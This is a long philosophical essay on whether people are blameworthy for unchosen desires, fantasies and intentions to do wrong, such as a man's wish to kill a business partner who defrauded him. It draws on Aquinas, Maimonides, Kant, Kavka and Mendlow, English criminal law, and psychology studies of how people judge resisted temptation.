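Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, placed the beginning of sin earlier than Abelard did. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that emotions are neither good nor bad in themselves, but that people are responsible for those they bring on themselves or could have checked. He borrows Aristotle's comparison that people rule their limbs as a master rules slaves, but rule their emotions as a statesman rules free citizens, who can resist him.

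Aquinas therefore counts even a sudden disorderly desire as a slight sin. A person could have checked that desire by turning his thoughts to something else, but he could not have checked every such desire, because another may arise while he is dealing with the first. Similarly, a typist can avoid any particular mistake but not all mistakes. Nobody would blame her much for one wrong letter, which fits Aquinas's view that these sins are slight. In *Aquinas on Our Responsibility for Our Emotions*, Murphy (1999) calls Aquinas's views on the subject very complex but defends them as plausible, partly because they fit people's conflicting intuitions.

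Catholics and Protestants later disagreed about desires that nobody could have stopped. According to CCEL's *Decree Concerning Original Sin*, the Catholic position dates from 17 June 1546, when the bishops at the Council of Trent declared that concupiscence, the inclination to sin that remains after baptism, cannot harm those who resist it. Saint Paul sometimes calls concupiscence sin, but the bishops said he does so because it comes from sin and leads to sin, not because it is "truly and properly sin".

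A century later, the Calvinist Westminster Confession (1646) used the same phrase to say the opposite. It held that God pardons the corruption that remains in believers, but that this corruption and all its "motions" are still truly and properly sin. An unbidden murderous wish would be one of these motions, however firmly the person resists it.

Couenhoven (2009), in *What Sin Is*, quotes the Westminster Larger Catechism's definition of sin as "any want of conformity to, or transgression of, any law of God". An unchosen desire can fail to conform to God's law. But Couenhoven objects that the definition also seems to cover a man with schizophrenia who curses God. Many modern theologians avoid this result by confining sin to competent, voluntary choices. Others, such as Marilyn McCord Adams, say that sin is a kind of uncleanness, for which people should feel shame rather than guilt.

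Couenhoven points out that this second proposal is in tension with the traditional Christian belief that sinners need forgiveness and deserve punishment. It is hard to see how anyone could deserve punishment for something that is not their fault. A defender of the Westminster view therefore needs to show that people can be at fault for desires they did not choose. Robert Adams's arguments about ingratitude and unjust anger would help, though he would not use them to justify punishment by the state.

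Augustine offered another solution by tracing unchosen desires back to a choice. *Augustine on Involuntary Sin* explains that *On Free Choice of the Will* begins from the idea that only voluntary acts are culpable. By the third book, finished in about 395, Augustine also applied the word "sin" to the ignorance and weakness that people inherit from Adam. On one interpretation, he thought they were guilty of these because they had all somehow taken part in Adam's choice. He had earlier discussed a man who knows that somebody will use his hand to write something disgraceful while he sleeps, and who gets drunk so that he won't wake up. The man is guilty even though he is asleep. This tracing theory can explain Doyle's guilt only if Doyle took part in a choice made long before he was born.

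### Coveting a house and adopting a maxim

Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, found separate prohibitions on coveting and desiring in the Ten Commandments. Exodus forbids coveting what belongs to a neighbour, while Deuteronomy also uses a second verb, which means "desire". In the *Mishneh Torah*, his code of Jewish law, he says the ban on desiring concerns only the heart, while the ban on coveting also concerns conduct.

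Suppose that Pike wants Doyle's house. On Maimonides's reading, Pike breaks the ban on desiring when he sets his heart on the house and begins to wonder how he could get it. He breaks the ban on coveting only if he pesters Doyle into selling it, even at a generous price. If he takes the house by force, he also breaks the ban on robbery. Maimonides warns that each step leads to the next and that robbery can end in bloodshed if the owner resists. He therefore thinks Pike can do wrong in his mind once he starts to consider how to get the house, but apparently not by feeling a moment's envy.

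Immanuel Kant also thought that an inclination by itself is not a fault. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he argues that an inclination can move a person's will only if she has adopted it into a maxim, a principle on which she acts. Doyle's maxim might be to kill anyone who ruins him. Kant considered natural inclinations good in themselves, and thought evil lay in maxims that put them above the moral law.

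The philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes a Kantian agent as "backing up" from her desires to decide whether they give her reasons to act. Critics reply that if desires come from outside reason, it is unclear why they should matter to her decision. *The Kantian's Desire*, a 2025 article on this dispute, answers that reason can give a desire importance in deliberation wherever it came from. Doyle's hunger counts in favour of lunch because he judges it worth satisfying, but he need not give any weight to his wish to kill. This account describes Doyle well while he is planning, but less well if he hits Pike with a spanner the moment he understands the accounts. A Kantian would have to say that he adopted a maxim in that moment without putting it into words.

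All these writers would agree that Doyle does wrong if he decides to murder Pike. They would disagree about his wish when it passes within minutes, and about the weeks he spends enjoying it without deciding anything:

| | The wish passes within minutes | He enjoys it for weeks but decides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Augustine | Not a complete sin | A sin of thought, less serious than deciding to kill |
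| Abelard | No sin | Not the sin of murder, unless he is ready to kill Pike |
| Aquinas | At most a slight sin | A serious sin if he takes pleasure in the killing itself |
| Council of Trent | No sin, if he is baptised and resists | A sin if he consents to the desire |
| Westminster Confession | A sin | A more serious sin |
| Kant | No wrong yet | Wrong if he has made it his policy to feed the wish |

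### Fantasy as something people do

Augustine recognised a middle stage between a passing wish and a decision. Montclair State University's *The "Three Stages of Sin" according to St. Augustine* quotes Aquinas's summary of a passage from *On the Trinity*, in which a person at this stage is satisfied with "the mere pleasure of thought". Such a person is often fantasising on purpose, so he can't excuse himself by saying that desires aren't chosen.

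Richardson (2013), in *The Morality of Mental Practical Action*, argues that some fantasies are wrong in themselves. He imagines a surgeon who is bored with routine operations and amuses himself by thinking of ways to kill his patient. Richardson wants to explain what is wrong with this without relying on the surgeon's character or on the chance that he will do it. The explanation should be simply that he is fantasising and that the fantasy is about murder. His argument runs roughly as follows:

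1. Choosing what to imagine is a practical activity, in which a person uses some standard to tell what is good.
2. Someone who imagines a murder for pleasure uses his own pleasure as the standard.
3. By this standard, the victim's murder would be good because it is pleasing.
4. The standard is therefore invalid, because a murder is not made good by pleasing somebody.
5. It is wrong to conduct a practical activity by an invalid standard.

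The third step is doubtful. A crime novelist may enjoy inventing a murder and think only that the inventing is good. Aquinas distinguished enjoying the thought of a sin from enjoying the sin one is thinking of. A preacher who is interested in adultery as a subject enjoys only the thought. Richardson's argument is more convincing about the surgeon if the idea of this patient dead on the table pleases him.

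Oxford University Press's OUPblog published a simpler argument, that a fantasy is wrong when it feeds an immoral desire. On this view, briefly imagining that you kick your boss in the shins is harmless, but returning to a fantasy and refining it may strengthen a desire you ought not to have. One reader replied that fantasies can be release valves that satisfy desires without hurting anyone, and that people can't easily tell whether they are feeding a desire or releasing it.

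Research on anger gives some reason to doubt that murderous daydreams release it, since Kjærvik and Bushman found no support for the popular belief that venting reduces anger. But they studied physical activities, not daydreams. If Doyle hates Pike more after each evening of imagining him dead, he can also tell from his own experience that the daydreams aren't releasing his anger.

Richardson also considers the objections that people need a private place to satisfy urges they can't act on, and that a free mind is essential to understanding oneself. Sher would add that no private thought is forbidden. These considerations support leaving people alone with their fantasies and exploring a frightening wish in order to understand it. They are a weaker defense of Doyle, who understands his wish perfectly well by the third week and goes back to it because he enjoys it.

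### Intending a wrong

When Doyle decides to kill Pike, he goes beyond wanting to, even if he has not left his chair. Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), explains that Doyle is now committed to watching for an opportunity, taking it when it comes, and avoiding anything that would make the killing impossible. Mendlow thinks this wrongs Pike even if Doyle is too incompetent to be dangerous. If Pike found out, he could say "How dare you?" and demand that Doyle give up the plan.

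Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, calls the idea behind this the Wrongful Intentions Principle: to intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. He says that philosophers rarely argue for it because it seems so obvious, and gives three reasons why it does:

1. A man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack seems just as bad as a murderer.
2. A man who gives up a plan to do wrong seems to have corrected a moral failing.
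3. People often think of an intention as the beginning of the act.

The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. If I intend to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, my intention is wrong even if he happens never to insult me again.

Kavka then describes a case in which he thinks the principle fails. The leaders of a country believe, correctly, that they can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. They can't bluff, because spies would probably find out, so they must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the leaders would have conclusive moral reasons not to.

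Kavka assumes that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, people should do whatever is most useful, provided there is little risk that this will lead them to do something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate will very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody will be hurt. So it is right to form the intention, even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

He attributes the result to the effects that intentions can have apart from the acts they lead to. The principle makes the morality of an intention depend only on the intended act. This usually works because an intention has few other important effects. An intention to retaliate is different because it works by influencing the enemy, and if it succeeds, the leaders will never carry it out. They may want to have the intention without any desire to retaliate.

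A rational and morally good leader could not form the intention to retaliate by willpower alone, because she would still see conclusive reasons against it. She would first have to change her values, perhaps through some kind of re-education, until she cared more about revenge than about innocent people. Kavka therefore reaches a further paradox, that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself.

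One can avoid these conclusions by holding that it is always wrong to intend to do wrong, whatever the consequences. Anthony Kenny used this principle to argue that nuclear deterrence is immoral. McMahan rejects this argument in *Deterrence and Deontology*, although he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence. If Kavka's leaders had no other way to save millions of lives, refusing to form the intention would look like caring too much about their own moral purity.

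However, the exception covers only people who form an intention in order to prevent the situation in which they would carry it out. Doyle intends to shoot Pike because he wants him dead, so Kavka's argument does not excuse him.

### What acting adds

Suppose that Doyle waits behind a hedge with a borrowed shotgun, intending to shoot Pike. In one version, Pike has flu and stays at home. In another, Pike walks past, and Doyle fires and misses. In a third, Doyle fires and kills him.

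The most obvious difference is that Pike dies in the third version. Doyle violates his right to life, and Pike's family has a grievance against Doyle that they don't have in the other versions. When Doyle fires and misses, he violates Pike's right not to be shot at. When Pike is at home in bed, Doyle has wronged him only by intending and preparing to kill him.

It is less clear whether Doyle is more to blame in the third version. Crisp's *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity* begins with Adam Smith's argument that blame should depend only on a person's intentions. A man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots another man make the same movement, so the movement can't be the basis for blame. Smith argued that the consequences can't be either, because they depend on luck. He observed that almost nobody sticks to this principle in practice, though everyone accepts it in theory.

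Crisp illustrates the conflict with a case of moral luck that he adapts from Thomas Nagel. Two equally careless drivers fail to notice a red light. One kills a pedestrian, and the other would have if anybody had been crossing. Most people would blame the first driver much more and expect her to feel far guiltier.

Smith thought our habit of judging by results was unjust but useful. He argued that nobody would be safe from suspicion if people resented bad intentions as much as bad deeds, and that punishing actual harm more severely encourages people to be careful. Crisp replies that Smith has to suppose that God approves of an injustice because it is useful. Crisp prefers to accept that the two drivers are equally to blame, because he thinks morality is concerned with what people will, and they willed the same thing.

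Nagel objected that luck affects the will too, since a coughing fit can interrupt a decision as easily as it can spoil someone's aim. He also pointed out that a man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if he had emigrated to Argentina in 1930. Crisp answers that we judge people morally by what they choose in their actual circumstances. The officer was not responsible for the rise of the Nazis, but we don't excuse him for that reason.

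Crisp gives the example of a woman who is about to will a murder when a sneeze stops her. He thinks she is just as bad a person as a successful murderer, but that she can't be blamed for willing a killing, because she never did. On this view, the important line in Doyle's case is pulling the trigger. He does the same wrong whether he hits Pike or misses, but not if Pike stays at home and Doyle never fires. Abelard would put the line earlier, at the point when Doyle became ready to shoot.

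A good reason to put it later is that Doyle can still change his mind while he waits behind the hedge. He may intend to shoot and find, when Pike comes round the corner, that he cannot do it. His intention leaves open whether he will go through with it, and firing settles that. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, whom Mendlow quotes, thought it took "more obstinacy in wickedness" to do something unlawful than merely to think of doing it.

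This also limits what we can conclude from Kavka's case of the man whose intended victim has a heart attack. Kavka supposes that nothing but the heart attack prevented the murder, and on that assumption the man is as bad as a murderer. But a real would-be killer who never gets his chance may not know whether he would have gone through with it. It seems fair to give him some benefit of the doubt, though not to call him innocent.

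There is no such doubt when Doyle fires and misses. He would have had more to answer for if he had killed Pike, including a death and a family's grief, but his choice is as bad as a murderer's. English judges can still give a shorter sentence for attempted murder than for murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence.

### When a desire is too strong to resist

Doyle might admit that he shot Pike but say that he could not help it. Philosophers usually try to distinguish compulsion, which excuses a person, from weakness of will, which does not. Gorman's *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* describes the standard view, which is that a weak-willed person could have resisted the desire and a compelled person could not. On this view, if Sam goes to a party when she knows she should study for her exam, she is at fault because she could have stayed in. A desire excuses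 an act only if it was impossible to resist, not just hard to resist.

Lawyers sometimes test the excuse that a desire was irresistible by asking whether the accused would have done the same thing with a policeman beside him. If Doyle would have waited for the policeman to leave, he could have resisted. Kant leaves even less room for this excuse, since he thinks a desire cannot move people to act unless they adopt it into a maxim.

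Gorman proposes that a person acts compulsively when her only reason for acting on a desire is to get rid of it, and she would give no weight to what the desire is for. A person with Tourette syndrome might shout a word just to relieve the urge. Sam, by contrast, gives some weight to going to the party because she thinks it will be fun. Gorman warns that familiar examples of compulsion can mislead. A woman who keeps checking her oven may be acting on a belief that her building will otherwise burn down, rather than on an overpowering desire.

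The two accounts agree about Doyle if he could have held back. But if his rage was irresistible, the standard view excuses him. On Gorman's account he did not act compulsively, because he wanted Pike dead and not just relief from the urge, though Gorman allows that such a person might be excused on other grounds. The accounts also disagree about a man who hates his urge to push strangers under trains and gives in just to be rid of it. Gorman's account seems too generous to him if he could have put up with the urge for another minute, since anyone who can do that to save a life ought to.

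An irresistible desire also does not excuse earlier choices. If Doyle knew he would lose control when he saw Pike, and went to Pike's house with a loaded gun, he is to blame for going. And the excuse covers only the act. Adams could accept that Doyle could not stop himself and still think him at fault for wanting Pike dead.

English courts treat such desires as a partial excuse for murder when they come from a mental abnormality. In *R v Byrne* (1960), a man who had strangled a young woman had violent sexual desires that he found very difficult or impossible to control. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced his conviction from murder to manslaughter but left his life sentence in place. Doyle's rage at being robbed would not qualify by itself, because he would need evidence of a recognised medical condition.

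### Why courts punish acts and not desires

English courts do not punish Doyle for wanting or even intending to kill Pike. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, he is guilty of attempted murder only if he does something "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Jones* (1990), a man bought shotguns, shortened the barrel of one, then got into his rival's car and pointed the loaded gun at him. The Court of Appeal regarded buying and shortening the gun as preparation, but held that a jury could find an attempt once he got into the car and took aim.

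A traditional reason for not punishing thoughts is that nobody can prove what another person thought. Blackstone wrote that "no temporal tribunal can search the heart". Mendlow answers that this is true of thoughts a person keeps entirely secret, but that nobody can punish a secret act either. People reveal their intentions by talking about them or writing them down. Under an American carjacking law, prosecutors may have to prove that a defendant was willing to kill the driver if necessary. They can do this with an accomplice's account of the plan, even if the defendant never took a step towards killing anyone.

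Mendlow accepts that intentions are hard to prove and that the police might rely too heavily on confessions. These are reasons for caution, but he thinks they don't explain why each punishment would be unjust. He compares them to the argument that torture produces unreliable information, which is true but not the main reason torture is wrong.

Other writers appeal to liberty. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that if courts punished every improper thought, everyone would be a criminal. H. L. A. Hart added that searching for guilty intentions would invade people's privacy and freedom. Mendlow replies that life would be just as intolerable if courts punished every unkind act. Courts punish only serious wrongs, and Mendlow argues that they could do the same with thoughts.

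The legal philosopher Antony Duff has a more principled argument from liberty. He holds that the state should treat people as able to respond to reasons, and therefore leave someone who intends a crime the chance to change his mind. Mendlow objects that Duff assumes, but needs to show, that the intention is not already a wrong that deserves punishment.

Mendlow's replies are more persuasive about intentions than about desires. A firm intention to kill may be as dangerous as reckless driving, and a man's friends may have heard him announce it. Desires to kill seem far more common than killings, and it is often hard to tell a desire from a fantasy. The difficulty of proof and the threat to liberty probably justify leaving desires unpunished. But they would not explain why it would be unjust to punish Doyle if he confessed his wish to a policeman and everyone believed him.

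Mendlow's own explanation does cover that case:

1. The state may punish a kind of wrong only if it could in principle use force to stop that wrong, simply because it is wrong. Mendlow calls this the Enforceability Constraint.
2. People have a right to mental integrity, which is a right not to have others manipulate their minds directly and by force.
3. This right forbids the state to remove a thought by force simply because the thought is wrong.
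4. So the state may not punish people for their thoughts.

Mendlow tests the third step by imagining a device that reliably detects evil intentions and removes them without doing other damage. Many people would still object if the police used it on Doyle, even though he would be better off without his wish and Pike would be safer.

The right is not absolute. Mendlow allows that doctors may sometimes force medication on a dangerous prisoner, and the police may stun a terrorist to stop him from setting off a bomb. Danger justifies these measures, not the wickedness of the person's thoughts. Mendlow does not even rule out detaining someone because of a dangerous thought, though he doubts a government could ever show this was necessary.

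The weakest part of the argument is the Enforceability Constraint. In its defense, Mendlow argues that if people have a right to do something, the state violates that right when it imposes terrible consequences on them for doing it. He also finds no existing crime that violates the constraint, but he admits that he has not fully defended it. One could object that a threat of punishment differs from the mind-altering device because it gives a person a reason and leaves the decision to him. This objection has some force for intentions but less for desires, because Doyle can't stop wanting Pike dead just to avoid prison. He could only hide the wish or take steps that might eventually weaken it.

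Wallace-Wolf (2021) offers a different principled reason in *Think Again*. He argues that the ability to think matters morally to everyone, and that thinking includes forming the beliefs and intentions that seem justified to you, even mistaken ones. This protects Doyle if he has concluded that Pike should die. It is less clear how it protects a wish that Doyle has never thought justified. Mendlow's right to mental integrity covers both.

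Adams was sure that the state should not punish people for their attitudes but not sure why, and Mendlow's argument also offers a reason. The argument does not depend on Doyle's wish being innocent, so Pike could be entitled to reproach him for it even though no court was entitled to punish him.

Courts consider a defendant's state of mind once he has acted. If Doyle kills Pike, the jury has to decide what Doyle intended, because that may determine whether he is guilty of murder. Mendlow argues in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020) that the punishment should still be for the criminal act, not for the state of mind as a separate wrong. He therefore takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate-crime laws punish people for their thoughts while claiming to punish only what they did.

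## Moral credit for resisting a bad desire

Most people who want to kill somebody never do it, though some have to try hard not to. Suppose that Doyle's sister had also put her savings into the firm. She is as sure as he is that Pike betrayed them, but she has never wanted Pike dead. When she sees Pike in town, she crosses the road and thinks about something else, whereas Doyle wants to kill him but walks on. Doyle seems to deserve more credit because he had to resist a desire to kill, yet his sister seems to be the better person because she had no such desire.

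### Virtue and continence

Aristotle would rank the sister higher. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes the temperate person, who has no bad appetites, from the continent person, who has them but refuses to follow them because he knows they are bad. He places the incontinent person, who gives in against his own judgement, below both. He compares the incontinent person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked person to a city that uses wicked laws.

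Continence in this sense requires more than not acting on a bad desire. Doyle is being careful, not continent, if he walks on only because there is a policeman at the corner.

Aristotle applies the distinction in its strict sense only to bodily pleasures, and speaks of continence about anger by analogy. Modern writers apply it more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* gives the example of someone who owns up to a mistake because it would be dishonest not to, but finds it hard. She is continent, whereas a fully honest person would own up without a struggle.

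Aristotle also notices that continence requires strong and bad appetites, because there is nothing great in resisting weak ones. So the more impressive a man's restraint is, the worse his appetites must seemingly be. Scarre (2013), in *The continence of virtue*, discusses the opposing idea that moral worth depends on effort, which would favour the continent man. He replies on Aristotle's behalf that becoming virtuous is hard, even if acting well is easy afterwards. But Scarre doubts that anyone becomes fully virtuous, and thinks of virtue as continence that has matured with practice.

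Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, also suggests that the sister may deserve credit for past effort. Perhaps she had a violent temper at fifteen and spent years learning to control it, as a hurdler trains until the jumps look effortless. He adds that she may be the sort of person who would resist a murderous wish if she had one. The *Magna Moralia*, whose attribution to Aristotle is disputed, calls the temperate man continent because he would resist bad desires if he had them.

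Neither point guarantees her any credit. If she was born placid, she had no temper to overcome. And nobody knows whether she could walk past a man she wanted to kill, because she has never had to. Doyle has shown that he can, so we have better evidence of his self-control than of hers, although hers may be just as good.

### Silencing

The sister might differ from Doyle only in having a wish so weak that she overcomes it without noticing. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that virtue differs from continence in kind. On his view, a virtuous person does not weigh her reasons for acting badly and find them too light. When virtue clearly requires something of her, those reasons are silent, meaning that they count for nothing. Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, explains the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

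1. Suppose a brave soldier treats the danger he is in as a reason to run away, though a weaker one than his reason to stay.
2. It is then natural to think that he feels some inclination to run.
3. If he does, he differs from a continent soldier only in how strong the inclination is.
4. So if virtue differs in kind from continence, the danger cannot count for him as a reason to run.

Many philosophers think this asks too much of people. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, argues that virtue can involve loss, and that a wise person recognises it. A soldier who stays at his post may lose his life, and it would be odd to say he has given up nothing. *Virtuous Construal* defends a narrower version of silencing, on which virtuous people need not be unfeeling. Haug agrees with Baxley that McDowell's view is false, but he thinks those who reject it must also give up the sharp distinction. If someone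 feels the loss of what she gives up, she will probably be tempted to keep it.

Whoever is right about the soldier, silencing is more plausible when the wrong is murder. The soldier stands to lose his life, which is worth keeping. Doyle's sister gives up nothing she could reasonably regret when she leaves Pike alone, because Pike's death is not worth having, so the objection about loss is no reason to expect her to feel torn.

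Haug separates two things that McDowell thinks virtue silences: considerations that would justify an act, and desires that would lead someone to do it. Three years after the theft, only the first is silenced in Doyle. He is convinced that the theft was never a reason to kill Pike, but he still wants him dead.

### Kant's cold philanthropist

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who has always enjoyed helping people, until his own grief leaves him indifferent to their troubles. He makes himself help somebody anyway, simply because it is his duty. Kant says this is the first time his action has genuine moral worth. Kant then imagines a man who is cold by temperament and helps from duty, and says this man can find in himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him.

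Neither man in Kant's example is tempted to hurt anyone. Both lack a good inclination, whereas Doyle has a bad one. So the example does not show that a good person has to struggle against temptation, though people sometimes read it that way. Kant is also comparing the two men with people who help only because they enjoy it. He does not say that helping from duty is less worthy when the person is glad to help.

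Long thinks Kant's point is mainly about what we can know. When duty and inclination conflict, it is easier to tell which of them moved a person. Kant also believed we have a duty to learn to take pleasure in what duty commands, which would make little sense if the pleasure spoiled the act. In *Complex Harmony*, Schuster (2020) notes that Kant even thought of virtue as a kind of inner freedom from competing motives.

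Applied to Doyle, the example shows that his restraint can have moral worth even if he feels no kindness towards Pike, but not that his hatred adds to that worth. The hatred only rules out the explanation that he spares Pike because he likes him. He might still be sparing him because he is afraid of prison.

### Maimonides on murder and ritual law

Maimonides found the same disagreement between the philosophers and the rabbis. He discusses it in the sixth of his *Eight Chapters*, an introduction to ethics in his *Commentary on the Mishnah*. Sefaria has the text in Hebrew and English under the title *פרק שישי* ("Chapter Six").

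According to Maimonides, the philosophers all rank a man who has no desire to do evil above one who has the desire and masters it. They grant that the second man may equal the first in many ways, but think his longing shows a bad disposition. The rabbis seem to have thought the opposite. They taught that greater people have greater evil inclinations, and that the reward is proportional to the effort. Rabbi Simeon ben Gamaliel said that a man should not say he doesn't want to eat meat with milk, wear cloth made of wool and linen, or enter into an incestuous marriage. He should say that he does want to, but that his Father in heaven has forbidden it.

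Maimonides replies that both sides are right, because they have different wrongs in mind. The philosophers mean acts that everyone recognises as evil, such as murder, theft, fraud and ingratitude. A noble soul has no desire for these and does not struggle to avoid them. The rabbis mean ritual offences, which are wrong only because the Law forbids them. As evidence, Maimonides points out that Simeon did not tell anyone to say, "I do want to kill, but God forbids it."

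This is a sensible solution. If a dish of meat and milk is bad only because God has forbidden it, wanting to eat it is as innocent as wanting to go to the beach on a working day. A man who would enjoy the dish but doesn't eat it also shows that he is obeying God and not just following his own tastes. But murder is bad for the victim whatever anyone has commanded, so a wish to commit it counts against a person even if he never acts on it.

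Maimonides's solution is less secure as a reading of the rabbis. He classes incest with mixing wool and linen, which is odd, and the Talmudic passage from which he takes the distinction lists forbidden sexual relations beside bloodshed and robbery. The sayings about great people and about reward don't mention ritual law. But even if Maimonides misread the rabbis, he could still be right that a desire must be innocent for resisting it to be better than not having it.

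### Difficulty from circumstances and from character

In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Philippa Foot argued that people disagree about moral effort because they talk as if there were only one kind of difficulty. Some difficulties give a person a chance to show great virtue, while others show that her virtue is incomplete. Schuster describes her example of a poor man who could steal without anyone finding out. If he isn't tempted, his poverty makes his honesty more impressive. If he has to fight an urge to steal, the difficulty comes from his own character, and he is at best continent.

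Doyle faces both kinds of difficulty. He deserves credit if he behaves decently after losing twelve years' work to a friend's dishonesty, but none for his vengeful streak. It is hard to say how much of his struggle comes from each, because the theft would not have made a different sort of man want to kill Pike. Comparing him with his sister helps, since she suffered the same theft and never wanted to kill Pike. But Buss's surveys suggest that Doyle's reaction is common, so the difference between them may reflect her unusual calm more than any unusual fault in him.

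Stohr's *Moral Cacophony* (2003) challenges the idea that when a person's character makes it hard for her to act well, she always lacks virtue. Her main example is the owner of a company that will fail unless she dismisses several employees she is fond of. A good employer would find this hard because she cares about them, and we would think less of her if she found it easy. Long borrows another of Stohr's cases, in which somebody has to tell a family that a relative has died. The person telling them ought to feel reluctant, and Long thinks this means she ought to feel some temptation not to do it. If Stohr is right, virtue sometimes requires the inner conflict that Aristotle's followers usually treat as a sign of mere continence.

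Schuster agrees that a virtuous person may find it painful to act well, but denies that she will be tempted to act badly. He imagines Veronica, who has to judge an art competition her daughter has entered. The daughter has little confidence, and her picture isn't good enough for a prize. Veronica judges fairly and never considers cheating, though it hurts her to disappoint her daughter. Connie is in the same position but has to overcome a temptation to cheat, so Schuster calls her continent. He also describes Connor, who is faithful to his partner but keeps thinking about how exciting an affair would be. Connor is not moved to have one, but he still falls short of virtue because he values the thrill of infidelity, which a virtuous person would not value at all.

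The line between Veronica and Connie may be too fine to apply to real people, who often cannot tell whether they are sad about an option or tempted by it. The contrast with Connor is clearer, and it explains why Stohr's argument does not help Doyle. He feels torn because he wants a man dead, whereas the employer in Stohr's example feels torn because her employees' jobs matter.

### A desire that nobody could satisfy innocently

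Doyle's wish began with a real injury and may fade. Long describes a worse situation, imagining that he constantly feels a powerful urge to kidnap people and torture them to death in his basement. He did not choose the urge and his struggles to get rid of it always fail, but he knows that acting on it would be wrong and never does. Some real people are in a similar position, including adults who are sexually attracted to children and never act on it.

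Long thinks we might give such a man credit for his restraint and accept that the urge is not his fault, but we would still be horrified, and nobody would hold him up as a moral ideal. Long concludes that blameworthy vice may differ from vice that is more like ill health. Aristotle also sets such cases apart. He says Phalaris, a notoriously cruel tyrant, may have restrained a desire to eat a child, but he calls this continence only by analogy, because the desire is outside the range of ordinary human vice. He considers such "brutish" states less evil than vice, though more alarming.

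The urge is no better on any of the other views. McDowell holds that a virtuous person would not feel it, and Maimonides holds that it shows a defect in the soul. Foot would trace the difficulty of resisting it to the man himself, since nothing in his circumstances explains that difficulty. Stohr could not defend him as she defends the employer, because he gives up nothing worth having by not torturing people. But Kant would find moral worth in the man's restraint if he holds back because torture is wrong.

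These views seem to conflict less if we judge the man's conduct, his desire and his character as a whole separately.

Long's man deserves a great deal of credit for his conduct. He does what he ought to do, for the right reason, and this is harder for him than for almost anyone else. He also deserves credit for precautions such as refusing to take a lodger. Aristotle observed that people who see a temptation coming can prepare themselves and so avoid giving in. Scarre compares two men who would rather stay in bed than drive their mothers to a hospital visit. Both get up, but only one wants to become the kind of person who would go gladly. Like that man, Long's man wants to change, though he never succeeds.

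His desire is bad because its object is another person's agony. Whether he is also to blame for it depends on who is right about control, since Adams could blame him and Levy would not. Schuster's view could support a gentler verdict, since he says internal obstacles such as phobias do not reflect on a person the way his attachments do. If the man cares about other people's pain in every other part of his life, his urge may be closer to a phobia than to cruelty.

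How good a person is overall depends on much more than one desire. Suppose a man who resists an urge to torture has a neighbour who has never felt that urge, but who cheats his tenants and neglects his children. Scarre points out that we don't think anyone especially virtuous for not being cruel to helpless creatures, so the neighbour gets no particular credit for lacking the urge. The man with the urge may well be the better person, because he cares more about what happens to other people. If two people were alike in everything else, including how firmly they would resist, it would be better to be the one without the urge.

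### Whether credit and fault are consistent

It may seem inconsistent to praise the man for resisting a desire while criticizing the desire itself. If stronger and nastier desires are harder to resist, resisting them would earn him more credit, so he could apparently improve himself by making his desires worse.

Long discusses a remark of Aristotle's that suggests an answer. It would be wicked to seek a war for the chance to be brave in it. People who are brave in a war still deserve credit, but their bravery doesn't make the war good. Similarly, a man can deserve credit for how he responds to a bad desire, even though he has no reason to want the desire and should want to be rid of it.

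A war is outside the soldier, whereas a bad desire belongs to the man who resists it. Even so, someone who blames him for the desire, as Adams might, can consistently give him full credit for never acting on it, because the blame is for what he wants and the credit is for what he does.

A person deserves less credit for resisting a bad desire if he made it harder to resist. Doyle may spend weeks feeding his hatred of Pike, then meet him in an empty car park and force himself to go home. He deserves some credit for going home, as a man does for putting out a fire he started, but less than if he had stopped feeding the hatred in the first week.

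## How people judge desires that are never acted on

Philosophers who compare Doyle with his sister often appeal to what people would say about the two. Psychologists have asked people about similar pairs, and the answers depend on who is asked and what the tempted person wants.

### Resisting temptation or never feeling it

In 2016 Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom published four experiments in which people compared two characters. In the first, both were children who had promised to tidy up and did. One found it hard to keep the promise because part of her wanted to break it, and the other found it easy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity* reports that 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults decided which character should get a prize for doing something good. Of the children, 78 per cent chose the character who wasn't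 tempted, while 69 per cent of the adults chose the one who had struggled.

The later experiments included children up to the age of eight and asked which character was "more good", with similar results. Starmans and Bloom's paper, *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak*, also covers characters who do the wrong thing. The youngest children again preferred the one who felt no conflict, while older children and adults judged someone more favorably if they had struggled before giving in.

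Starmans and Bloom suggest that children first see inner conflict as bad and later learn to value willpower. But young children may find it hard to understand that someone can want two things at once. Zhao and Kushnir (2022), in *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, removed the lines saying that the tempted character also wanted to do right, so that she just gave up something she wanted. They tested 192 children aged four to nine and 193 adults. Eight- and nine-year-olds now agreed with the adults that the character who had given something up deserved more praise. Six- and seven-year-olds agreed only when the sacrifice was physical. So the original result may partly reflect what children understand about minds, as well as what they admire.

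Adults do not always prefer the person who struggles either. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) describes a 2024 study by McManus and colleagues in which two adults each find a wallet and return it. Most people thought better of the one who was never tempted to keep the cash. In 2018, Jonathan Berman and Deborah Small found that this preference depends on the temptation. When a character had promised himself he would go to the gym but was tempted to eat pizza instead, people admired him for resisting. When he was tempted to steal, they preferred someone who had never wanted to. Berman and Small explain that people look for willpower in the first situation and purity in the second.

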